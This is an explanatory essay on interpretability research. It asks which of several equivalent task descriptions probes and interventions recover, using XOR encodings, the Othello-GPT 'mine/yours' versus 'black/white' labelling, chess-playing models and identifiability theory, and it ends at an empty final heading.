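# Which of several equivalent task descriptions does interpretability recover?

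## Equivalent descriptions, probes and interventions

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying its activations, the internal numbers it computes for each input. A researcher usually starts with a guess that the network tracks some variable, such as the tense of a verb or the position of the pieces in a game, and uses it in certain steps. This choice of variables and steps is a description of the task, which some authors call a "formalization".

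A task often has several mathematically equivalent descriptions, meaning that they give the same output for every input or that the variables of each can be computed from those of the other without loss. This makes a positive result hard to interpret. If a researcher looks for one description in a network and finds it, the network may work that way, but the method might have found any equivalent description just as easily. If so, the result reflects which description the researcher chose to look for and provides little evidence about how the network works.

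### Four points on a square

Suppose a network stores two bits, a and b. We can describe what it stores as the pair (a, b) or as the pair (a, a XOR b), where XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Both pairs contain the same information, because XOR-ing the two members of the second pair gives back b.

| a | b | a XOR b | a OR b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
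| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Now suppose the network has two activations, one equal to a and one equal to b, so that the four cases sit at the corners of a square. A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a chosen variable from activations. A linear probe can only compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, so it divides the square with one straight line. A vertical line separates a = 0 from a = 1 and a horizontal line does the same for b, so linear probes can predict both variables correctly in all four cases.

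No line separates the 1s of a XOR b from its 0s, because the two 1s lie on one diagonal and the two 0s on the other. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) sets out the proof, which goes back to Minsky and Papert in 1969. Suppose the probe computes w₁a + w₂b + c and outputs 1 when the result is positive. To be right at all four corners, it needs c < 0, w₂ + c > 0, w₁ + c > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c < 0. Adding the middle two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, but adding the outer two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0, so all four cannot hold. A line can get at most three of the four corners right (75%), for example by computing OR.

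If two activations store a and b, and a third stores a XOR b, a linear probe can read a XOR b directly from the third. It can also compute a XOR b if the third activation stores a AND b, since a + b − 2(a AND b) equals a XOR b. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) explains that the extra dimension makes the two values of XOR linearly separable, which they are not in the plane.

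The example also works in reverse. If a network's two activations are a and a XOR b, a linear probe reads the XOR perfectly but reaches at most 75% accuracy on b. Both networks contain the same information, but the probe's results for b and the XOR are swapped because they depend on the encoding, the way a network lays out a variable's values in its activations.

Large language models seem to contain many such extra coordinates. In the 2024 post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks reported that linear probes often succeed on XORs that have no obvious use for the model. One commenter partly failed to replicate this on another model. Probes reached over 90% accuracy on the separate features but at most 75% on their XOR, which a probe could achieve by computing only OR. Other commenters disagreed about whether models compute XORs because some turn out to be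 useful, or whether XORs arise from interference between features. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studied a toy network in which a linear probe can read both a feature and an XOR, but needs much larger weights for the XOR. Researchers commonly train probes with a penalty on large weights, so the training procedure favours the plain feature.

### Three kinds of equivalence

Relabelling changes only names, as when one researcher writes 1 for "true" and 0 for "false" and another does the reverse. Flipping the signs of a linear probe's weights and threshold turns a probe for one labelling into a probe for the other. Nothing inside the network could make one labelling right and the other wrong.

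Re-encoding replaces the variables with others from which one can recover the originals exactly, as when (a, b) becomes (a, a XOR b). Describing an Othello board in terms of "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white is also a re-encoding, since it combines each disc's colour with whose turn it is. Which encoding a network uses is an empirical question. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of earlier activations, so the encoding affects what the next layer can compute easily. It also affects what "change a and leave the rest alone" means. If a = 0 and b = 1, flipping a while holding b fixed gives a = 1, b = 1, but flipping a while holding a XOR b fixed at 1 gives a = 1, b = 0. The network may give different outputs for these two states.

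Two descriptions can also compute the same function by different steps. Consider a task with four objects w, x, y and z, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does: (w = x) = (y = z). One algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Another carries the identity of w forward and makes all the comparisons in the last step. The algorithms agree on every input, so input-output tests cannot distinguish them. But their intermediate values differ and cannot be translated into each other, since knowing whether w equals x does not reveal w. If the network follows one of these algorithms, its intermediate activations should show which.

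### Reading activations and changing them

In a probing experiment, a researcher freezes the network, collects its activations at some layer for a set of labelled inputs, trains a probe to predict the labels from those activations, and reports how well it does so (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network, often a multilayer perceptron (MLP). It can learn curved boundaries, so it would classify all four corners of the XOR square correctly. Any probe is trained separately from the network, and the procedure doesn't check whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

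A circuit is a set of units and connections in a network that researchers say carries out a given behaviour. This is a claim about the steps the network takes, so testing it means changing activations as well as reading them. The standard test is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a "base" input and a "source" input, then repeats the base run with some activations overwritten by those from the source run. If those activations stand for a variable in a proposed algorithm, the output should match what the algorithm gives for the base input when that variable takes its value from the source input. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps in which the two outputs match. The test needs an alignment map, a function that specifies which activations stand for which variable.

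*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which whether a description holds depends on how its variables are mapped to activations. The network computes the AND of two bits correctly on all four inputs. It rotates the input pair by 20 degrees to get two activations, adds them, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is positive. Suppose the first activation stands for the first bit. On the base input (0, 1) the activations are −0.34 and 0.94. On the source input (1, 1) the first activation is 0.60. Swapping it in gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false". The algorithm predicts "true", since both bits should now be 1. The description therefore fails under this map, but every prediction holds if one rotates the activations back before each swap and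 forward again afterwards. A linear probe would not reveal the problem, because it reads both bits perfectly with or without the rotation.

In larger networks nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so Geiger and colleagues train one to maximize IIA. In a network that had learned the four-object task, IIA in the first layer reached 1.00 with the two equalities as variables. With the identity of the first object as the variable, it stayed between 0.49 and 0.52, about chance, although the algorithm that uses this variable solves the task equally well. They also ran the search on random, untrained networks. It did not raise IIA when the layers were small, but it did when they were orders of magnitude wider than the input, which shows that a search with enough freedom can find some agreement even where the network has learned nothing.

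### Why information content cannot choose

Defining a network as "containing" b when its activations carry information about b cannot distinguish two encodings related by an invertible function. The mutual information I(T; R) is the number of bits that activations R provide about a variable T, or the uncertainty about T minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows R. By the data-processing inequality, applying a function c to R never increases this information, so I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R)). If c has an inverse, applying the same inequality to the inverse gives I(T; c(R)) ≥ I(T; R), so the two are equal. On the square, with all corners equally likely, either encoding provides exactly one bit about b and one bit about a XOR b.

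Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a perfect probe of BERT, a language model that turns sentences into lists of vectors, would yield facts about language but none about BERT. Different sentences almost certainly give different vectors, so one could in principle recover a sentence from its vectors. The vectors therefore hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

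Any preference a probe shows between such encodings must therefore come from limits on the probe. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) includes these limits in its definition of usable information, which is how much R improves the best prediction of T by any predictor from a chosen set. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, but hardly any usable information for a reader who cannot break the code. In the XOR square, a linear probe that outputs probabilities does best on the usual logarithmic score by ignoring both activations and always answering 50%, so the usable information is zero bits even though the mutual information is one bit. Adding a third activation that stores the XOR raises the usable information to one bit.

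Restricting probes to weighted sums has some justification, because the network's next layer also starts with weighted sums. But the match is rough at best, since that layer can then apply a nonlinear step and compute an XOR.

### The argument over probe capacity

In 2019 and 2020, researchers disagreed about how strong a probe should be, mostly in work on grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, suspected that strong probes were learning the task on their own. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can predict only by memorising it. On the language model ELMo, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random tags with 71.2%. An MLP scored 97.3% and 92.8%. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5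 for the MLP.

Pimentel and colleagues objected that if the aim is to estimate information, one should always use the most accurate probe, however complex. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of how people learn words. But they still called for a rigorous measure of how easy a property is to extract. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. On one ELMo layer, an MLP had similar accuracy on real tags (97.5%) and random ones (91.9%), but the description lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argued for reporting accuracy and complexity together, since a researcher can game either one alone.

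Control probes remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents selectivity as a remedy for misleading accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared 50 probes with versions trained on shuffled labels, all of which scored lower. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, also compares probes with a floor, the score that simple features of the input reach by themselves. The headroom is the gap between the floor and the best possible score. Published probes for the coordinates of places in New York City explained 22% and 36% of the variance, depending on the size of the language model, while short letter sequences from the place names explained 33%.

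A network may not use the information that a probe can decode from it, as two experiments from 2020 showed. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from the simplest model with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a model trained on mixed tenses. Much of the signal came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with.

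Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted properties from BERT's activations and measured how well it still predicted words. Deleting detailed part-of-speech information cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it to 56.5%. A linear probe could also detect where phrases begin, with 85.1% accuracy against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer, but deleting that information left word prediction almost unchanged at 94.2%. The sizes of these effects may be unreliable, because *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found the original deletion method imprecise. In two of three cases, deleting random directions did more harm than deleting the targeted property.

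### Three possible outcomes

When a test supports a description, the result can mean three different things.

The evidence may single out one description because the equivalent descriptions failed the same test. The four-object network comes close to this case. The two equalities passed and the identity of the first object did not, at least when the alignment maps are restricted to rotations.

The evidence may identify only a class of descriptions. A linear probe that reads a and b perfectly would still do so after any invertible linear mixing of the two activations, as in the AND network. The probe's success rules out the encoding (a, a XOR b) but none of these mixtures. Researchers then say that the description is identifiable, or fixed by the evidence, "up to a linear map", a phrase with a precise meaning in the theory of what training data determine.

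A test may also confirm the description a researcher tried when a rival description would have passed too. Marks's discussion of XORs, which *Compressed Computation* takes up, gives a clear example. Suppose b is 0 in every example used to train a probe for a. Then a and a XOR b have the same values on those examples, and the probe may have learned either one. Its accuracy is the same in both cases until it is given an input with b = 1, where a and a XOR b have opposite values.

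## The Othello board: black and white, or mine and yours

In a well-known case involving the board game Othello, researchers tried two equivalent descriptions on the same network and got opposite results. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs of their colour on an 8-by-8 board that starts with two discs of each colour in the middle. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of one or more opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. Black starts, and a player with no legal move passes.

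In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on this game. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with eight layers and 512 activations per move in each layer. Its input is a list of the squares played so far, such as "D3, E3", and its only task in training was to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. Nobody told it the rules, the colours or that there is a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memory cannot explain this, because a copy that never saw a game opening with C5, one of the four possible first moves, made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

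Since the legal moves depend on the position, Li and colleagues suspected that the network computed the position internally. They trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, which is how a human player would describe the board. Linear probes got 20% to 23% of squares wrong in every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong in the seventh layer, compared with about 26% for the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

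They also checked whether the network used this information. They adjusted its activations step by step until the nonlinear probe classified one square as a different colour, then let the network continue. Its predicted moves mostly became the legal moves for the altered board.

### Changing the labels

Neel Nanda followed up on the network that Li and colleagues had released. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda reported that linear probes work after all if discs are labelled "mine" when they belong to the player about to move and "yours" when they belong to the opponent, so that every disc changes its label each time the turn passes. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then reported in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the best linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels and at most 75.0%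 with black and white.

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own network of the same design and found the same gap. The table lists the accuracies of their linear probes next to those of the nonlinear probes that Li and colleagues trained on the original network.

| Layer | Linear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty |
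|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 90.8% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 94.8% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 99.5% | 95.4% |

The two labellings differ by an XOR. Let c be 1 for a black disc and 0 for a white one, and let t be 1 when White is to move and 0 when Black is. Then c XOR t is 1 exactly when the disc belongs to the player to move. As with the two bits on the square, this step can be undone, and the list of moves determines t, so the two labellings carry the same information.

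This also explains why the linear probes failed. If the network stores each disc's owner and the turn in separate directions, then colour is the XOR of the two, which a linear probe cannot read, as on the four-point square. Averaged over a game, slightly under half the squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 73% of the time, close to the 75% in the table. A nonlinear probe can compute the XOR itself, which is why it succeeded with the colour labels.

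### What the interventions add

Nanda and colleagues repeated the editing experiment with a much simpler method. A linear probe has one direction in activation space for each state of each square. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", they added a multiple of its "mine" direction to the activations at every layer. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both illegal moves that were predicted and legal moves that were missed. Errors averaged 2.72 per position without any edit, 0.10 with this method, and 0.12 with the older method, which used the nonlinear probe. For edits that emptied an occupied square, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

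These numbers show that the network uses the information the probes read, but not which labelling it uses. On any single position, turning one of "your" discs into one of "mine" is the same edit as changing the disc's colour, and both kinds of probe guided that edit about equally well. With relative labels, one fixed vector per square works whoever is to move, whereas with absolute labels, the vector that makes a disc black on one turn would make it white on the next.

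To tell the two descriptions apart, an experiment would have to edit whose turn it is without changing the discs. If the network labels discs as "mine" and "yours", its predicted moves should stay the same, because those labels have not changed. If it labels them as black and white, it should predict the opponent's legal moves instead.

The board also doesn't fully explain how the network plays. Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had almost no effect, although the probes were most accurate there. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete correct board. They suspected that simpler rules suffice when few squares are empty, but edits to the board still worked in these late positions, leaving 0.11 errors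 on average.

### Why the player's point of view suits the task

Hazineh and colleagues point out that the rules for legal moves refer only to one's own discs and the opponent's. A move to an empty square is legal if, in some direction from that square, there is a run of "yours" followed by a "mine". Stated in terms of black and white, the rule needs two versions, one for each player, and a way to choose between them. A human player keeps one colour throughout the game, so "mine" and "yours" always refer to the same colours. But Othello-GPT has to predict Black's and White's moves alternately with the same weights, and relative labels let it use one version of the rule for both.

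With relative labels, a program that updated a stored board after each move would have to relabel every disc each turn. A transformer does not work that way because, as Nanda and colleagues note, building each board from the last over a whole game would require as many layers as there are moves.

The network's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier positions in the input, give some support for this account. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to moves by the player about to move and others that attend only to the opponent's. Each head therefore alternates between odd and even moves as the turn changes, which a head that tracked Black would not do. In Hazineh and colleagues' network, nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers were of these two types.

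Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, also trained linear probes to recognise illegal moves. The probes could distinguish moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would have been legal if it were the opponent's turn. The last type satisfies the legality rule with "mine" and "yours" exchanged, so the network encodes information about whose discs are whose beyond the list of moves it should predict.

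### How much is 75% worth?

To tell whether a linear probe that gets 75% of squares right has found part of a black-and-white board, we need to know how well one could predict the squares without the network. Garg measures this with two exactly defined quantities, the floor and the headroom.

Let T be the variable the probe predicts, I the network's whole input, and O a simpler summary of the input that the researcher chooses in advance. The floor is the share of T's variance that the best possible predictor could explain from O:

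floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

Here Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in T once one knows O, and E averages it over inputs. The ceiling has the same formula with I in place of O, and the headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. A probe's score can then be restated as the share of the headroom it recovers:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For variables with a few possible values, such as the state of a square, Garg uses accuracy instead of variance explained.

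The headroom can shrink because the summary already fixes the answer, which raises the floor, or because the full input reveals little more than the summary, which lowers the ceiling. Garg trained transformers to pool the results of several studies and then tested them on noisier data. The probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so the lower score doesn't show that the network's representation got worse. Published probes read the age group of a chatbot's user from the model's activations with 98% accuracy, but a classifier given only the wording of the conversation also reached 98%.

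In Othello the moves determine the board, so the ceiling is exactly 100%. For the floor, Garg used three summaries of the moves, each adding to the last and none accounting for flips. The move number and the square's position give 62% accuracy. Adding information about the last few moves raises this to 66%. Adding who played on each square, and how long ago, gives 80% for black and white and 81% for "mine" and "yours". This last summary describes the board as it would look if discs never flipped, so the headroom above it measures knowledge of the flips.

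| Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 74% | 80% | −30% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 89% | 80% | 45% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99% | 81% | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white does worse than a predictor with no access to the network. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that the network linearly represents even part of a black-and-white board. This conclusion depends on the choice of summary, since the same probe recovers 33% of the headroom above the 62% floor. The 80% floor also comes from a nonlinear predictor, which is a hard standard for a linear probe, so Garg repeated the comparison using only linear predictors. Adding the network's activations to the placement summary lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points for black and white and raised it by 18 points for "mine" and "yours".

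Garg trained the nonlinear probe on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than Li and colleagues used, and treats its 45% as a lower bound. The 98.3% that Li and colleagues reached would be about nine-tenths of the same headroom. With enough examples, a nonlinear probe therefore recovers the flips under either labelling, and we cannot tell from a lower bound which labelling the network uses. The preference for "mine" and "yours" appears only with a linear probe.

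### Looking for a second board

A network could store the board more than once, and a probe that finds one copy would not reveal the others. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested for further copies in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They trained a linear probe for each square on activations from the end of the fifth layer, using 50,000 games and the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". The probes reached 99.4% accuracy. Each probe uses two directions in activation space to distinguish the three labels. Singh and colleagues set the activations to zero along both directions and trained a new probe on what remained. Its accuracy was 33%, which they describe as no better than random. They concluded that the representation is unique.

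The test rules out a second copy in that layer from which a linear probe could read "mine" and "yours". It would miss a copy that only a nonlinear probe could read. It would also miss a black-and-white board stored in its own directions, because the new probe would have to XOR each colour with the turn, which a linear probe can't do. Linear probes for black and white perform poorly, which makes a linear board of that kind unlikely, but this evidence comes from separate experiments. The 33% is slightly odd, because always answering "empty" would be right about 46% of the time on ordinary positions. Guessing among three equally common answers would score 33%, so Singh and colleagues may have weighted the three answers equally.

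The main part of their paper shows how an early choice of labels carries over into later work. They described individual neurons with short decision trees, or sequences of yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance in 913 of the 2,048 neurons they examined in the fifth layer. All the questions about who owned a disc used "mine" and "yours", so the result shows that these labels work well but does not compare them with black and white.

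### Chess

Results from chess seem to repeat the pattern. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers on 16 million human games written as text. For each square, a linear probe chose among 13 options: empty, or one of six piece types belonging to either side. The probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger network, compared with 74.7% in an untrained one. Karvonen then subtracted the vector for a piece that the network was about to move. On a board without that piece, 40.5% of the unedited network's moves would have been legal, compared with 92.0% after the edit.

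But this experiment could not have shown that black and white were the better labels. Karvonen adopted the relative labels from Nanda and colleagues and trained one set of probes on White's moves and a separate set on Black's. Within each set, "mine" always refers to the same colour, so the probes would have scored the same under either labelling.

Relative labels may also be less useful to a network in chess than in Othello. Chess pieces never change sides, and the rules differ slightly between the colours, since white and black pawns move in opposite directions.

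Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 other chess networks and found little sign that most of them use the board that linear probes read. They tried to provoke illegal moves with an opponent that chose legal moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, this opponent succeeded in 54% of games, while one that played random moves succeeded in 67%. An opponent that directly sought positions where the network favoured an illegal move succeeded in 97%.

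Researchers can depend less on their own labels by letting an algorithm look for variables without any. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the chess and Othello networks. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each list of activations from only a few of them. One direction from the chess network was active when the player to move had a knight on f3. The researchers still used labels to score the autoencoders, comparing the directions with a list of board properties they had drawn up beforehand, and they acknowledge that the scores are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions.

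### One board, several factorizations

Even with "mine" and "yours" settled for Othello, there is more than one way to describe how the network stores the board. The linear probes use 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions share parts. Their probe learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each state, and a linear map that turns the network's activations into a matrix B. The score for square s being in state c is

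score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

so all the squares share the same three state vectors. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, this probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes. A standard compression of the linear probes to the same size reached only 85%.

The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were its neighbours on the board. Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, built by adding up a random vector for each square and state. This probe was also 99% accurate, but board distance explained only 24% of the variance in similarity between its square vectors, compared with 54% for Othello-GPT.

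The evidence does not favor one factorization over the others. A version of the probe with separate vectors for rows and columns also worked, and edits based on either version or on the plain linear probes brought the errors in predicted moves close to zero. When the square vectors have 64 numbers each, the factored probe is just the linear probes rewritten. Lee and colleagues therefore do not claim that the network itself represents the board in factored form.

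The choice between black and white and "mine" and "yours" had a clearer outcome, but the first experiments did not reveal it. Li and colleagues' measurements are equally consistent with a linear board in "mine" and "yours" and a nonlinear board in black and white. The failure of their linear probes could equally have meant that the labels were wrong or that the network stored the right variable in a complicated way, and the success of their nonlinear probes made the second reading natural. The network's activations became evidence against the black and white labels only after Nanda thought of another labelling and trained a probe on it.

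## What training data fix about a representation and what they leave free

Two research groups trained separate Othello networks and found the same preference for "mine" and "yours". Perhaps any network that predicts the moves equally well must share this preference. Statisticians call this kind of question one of identifiability. A model is identifiable if different values of its parameters θ always give different predictions, so that p_θ = p_θ′ implies θ = θ′. Unlimited data would then determine the parameters exactly.

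Neural networks fail this test because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function. Researchers therefore ask a weaker question: whether networks that make the same predictions must have the same activations, up to some simple change of coordinates.

### The freedom in the last layer

Most language models end in the same way. For a text x, the network computes a list of M last-layer activations, f(x). It also has a learned vector g(y) of M numbers for each token y, the words and word pieces in its vocabulary. The score of each token, or logit, is the dot product of the two, and the probabilities are

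p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Take any invertible M-by-M matrix A. Replace f(x) by Af(x), and replace each g(y) by A⁻ᵀg(y), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose. The new logits are

(Af(x))ᵀ(A⁻ᵀg(y)) = f(x)ᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg(y) = f(x)ᵀg(y)

Every logit stays the same, so no amount of text can distinguish the two networks by their predictions.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that, under a "diversity condition", this is the only freedom that f has. Suppose a second network, with activations f′ and token vectors g′, gives the same probabilities for every text. For any two tokens y and z, the ratio p(y | x)/p(z | x) is the same in both networks. The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

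(g(y) − g(z))ᵀf(x) = (g′(y) − g′(z))ᵀf′(x)

We can choose M pairs of tokens and make the differences between their vectors the columns of two matrices, L for f and L′ for f′. The M equations then become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices have inverses, then f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x), so one fixed matrix converts f into f′ for every text.

The diversity condition requires pairs of tokens whose vector differences span all M dimensions, which takes at least M + 1 tokens. The smallest version of the language model GPT-2 has 768 last-layer activations and about 50,000 tokens, which is more than enough. Othello-GPT has 512 activations but only 60 squares to choose from. The differences between 60 vectors span at most 59 dimensions, so about 450 dimensions of its last layer have no effect on its predictions and could hold any version of the board. The theorem therefore cannot explain why the same labels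 fit both Othello networks better.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a network stores the bits a and b in two last-layer activations and predicts one of three tokens, P, Q and R, whose vectors are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Let A be the map that adds the second activation to the first. The matching change to the token vectors turns Q's into (2, −2) and leaves the other two unchanged.

| a, b | Activations, first network | Activations, second network | Logits of P, Q, R in both |
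|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0, 2, 0 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0, 0, 2 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0, 2, 2 |

A linear probe can read the same variables from both networks. To read a, it takes the first activation in the first network, and subtracts the second activation from the first in the second network. In general, if the weights w read a variable from f(x), the weights A⁻ᵀw read it from Af(x). A linear probe cannot read a XOR b from either network. No network with two last-layer activations and these predictions could store (a, a XOR b) there, even though that pair carries the same information as (a, b).

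The geometry differs between the two networks. In the first, switching on a moves the activations along (1, 0) and switching on b moves them along (0, 1), at a right angle. In the second, the directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Sparsity also differs, since an input with only b switched on has one nonzero activation in the first network and two in the second.

Even the direction of a is ambiguous in the second network. Switching on a moves the activations along (1, 0), but the probe that reads a has weights (1, −1). A researcher who tried to increase a by adding the probe's weights to the activations would also lower b.

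### Which linear findings follow from the predictions

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to networks that fail the diversity condition or have different numbers of activations. If two such networks make the same predictions, only the parts of their activations that affect the logits must be linearly related. The other parts can differ in any way.

They used this to ask which linear patterns in language models follow from the predictions alone. Suppose a linear probe on a text's activations gives the same probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the network gives when the text is followed by "Is the text written in English?" If the directions involved lie within the parts of the representations that affect the logits, such a probe exists either for every network that makes the same predictions or for none.

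Another well-known pattern is that the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is roughly parallel to the one from "lucky" to "luckiest". For token vectors, this means that in the model's predictions, the logarithm of p(easy)/p(easiest) is a fixed multiple of the logarithm of p(lucky)/p(luckiest), whatever text comes before. Models with equal predictions must therefore share the pattern, but only in the part of their vectors that affects the logits. Researchers also see it in plots of whole vectors, where distortions in the other parts could have hidden it. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may happen to hold in these models, or that the architecture or training algorithm favours some of the equivalent networks over others.

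### Nearly equal predictions

Separately trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem is useful only if similar predictions lead to similar activations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that networks can have dissimilar activations even when the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions is small. The KL divergence, the usual measure of how similar predictions are, is the average of log p(y | x)/p′(y | x) over outputs drawn from the first network.

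One construction starts with a network that is confident about one label for each input. It shuffles the label vectors and moves each cluster of activations along with its label. The favoured label keeps nearly all the probability, but no linear map turns the old arrangement into the new one. As the length of the label vectors increased from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two sets of activations, never rose above 0.001.

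Training an image classifier twice with only two last-layer activations produced a similar rearrangement. Pictures of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The canonical correlation between the networks was only 0.55, although their test losses were almost equal at 1.19 and 1.18. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their predictions were not nearly the same.

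Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) showed in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that similar logits guarantee similar activations up to a linear map. Logit distance and KL divergence differ in how they treat unlikely tokens. Halving a probability of one in a million barely affects the KL divergence, but it shifts the logarithm as much as halving a probability of one half. If no probability falls below τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million and the bound is useless in practice.

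This affects distillation, in which a "student" network learns to copy the predictions of a "teacher". In Nielsen and colleagues' experiments, students that matched the teacher's logits kept more of its linearly readable concepts than students trained on the KL divergence.

### Earlier layers

The proof of linear identifiability relies on the logits being weighted sums of the last layer's activations. Earlier activations pass through nonlinear steps first, so another network could scramble them nonlinearly and undo the scrambling a few layers later without changing any prediction. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, the last layers were much more closely related by linear maps than the three earlier layers they checked. The strongest evidence about the Othello board comes from earlier layers, so the proof does not apply to it.

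*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee for these layers. Suppose the layers after a given one stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Two networks with the same outputs then have the same activations in that layer, up to a rigid motion (a rotation, reflection or shift) and an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). The error is zero when L is 0. If distances can change by 10%, the square root is already 0.46, and if they can double, it is 1.73. Unlike the matrix in the example above, a rigid motion preserves angles and distances, but it can still rotate the axes. The condition on distances is also hard to test in a real network.

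Some internal quantities can be defined without choosing axes. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) considers how strongly each input token influences the output. If two sufficiently smooth models have similar logits, and the two models' logits stay similar to each other when any one input position changes slightly, then these influences must also be similar, given mild further assumptions.

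### Why agreement is not enough

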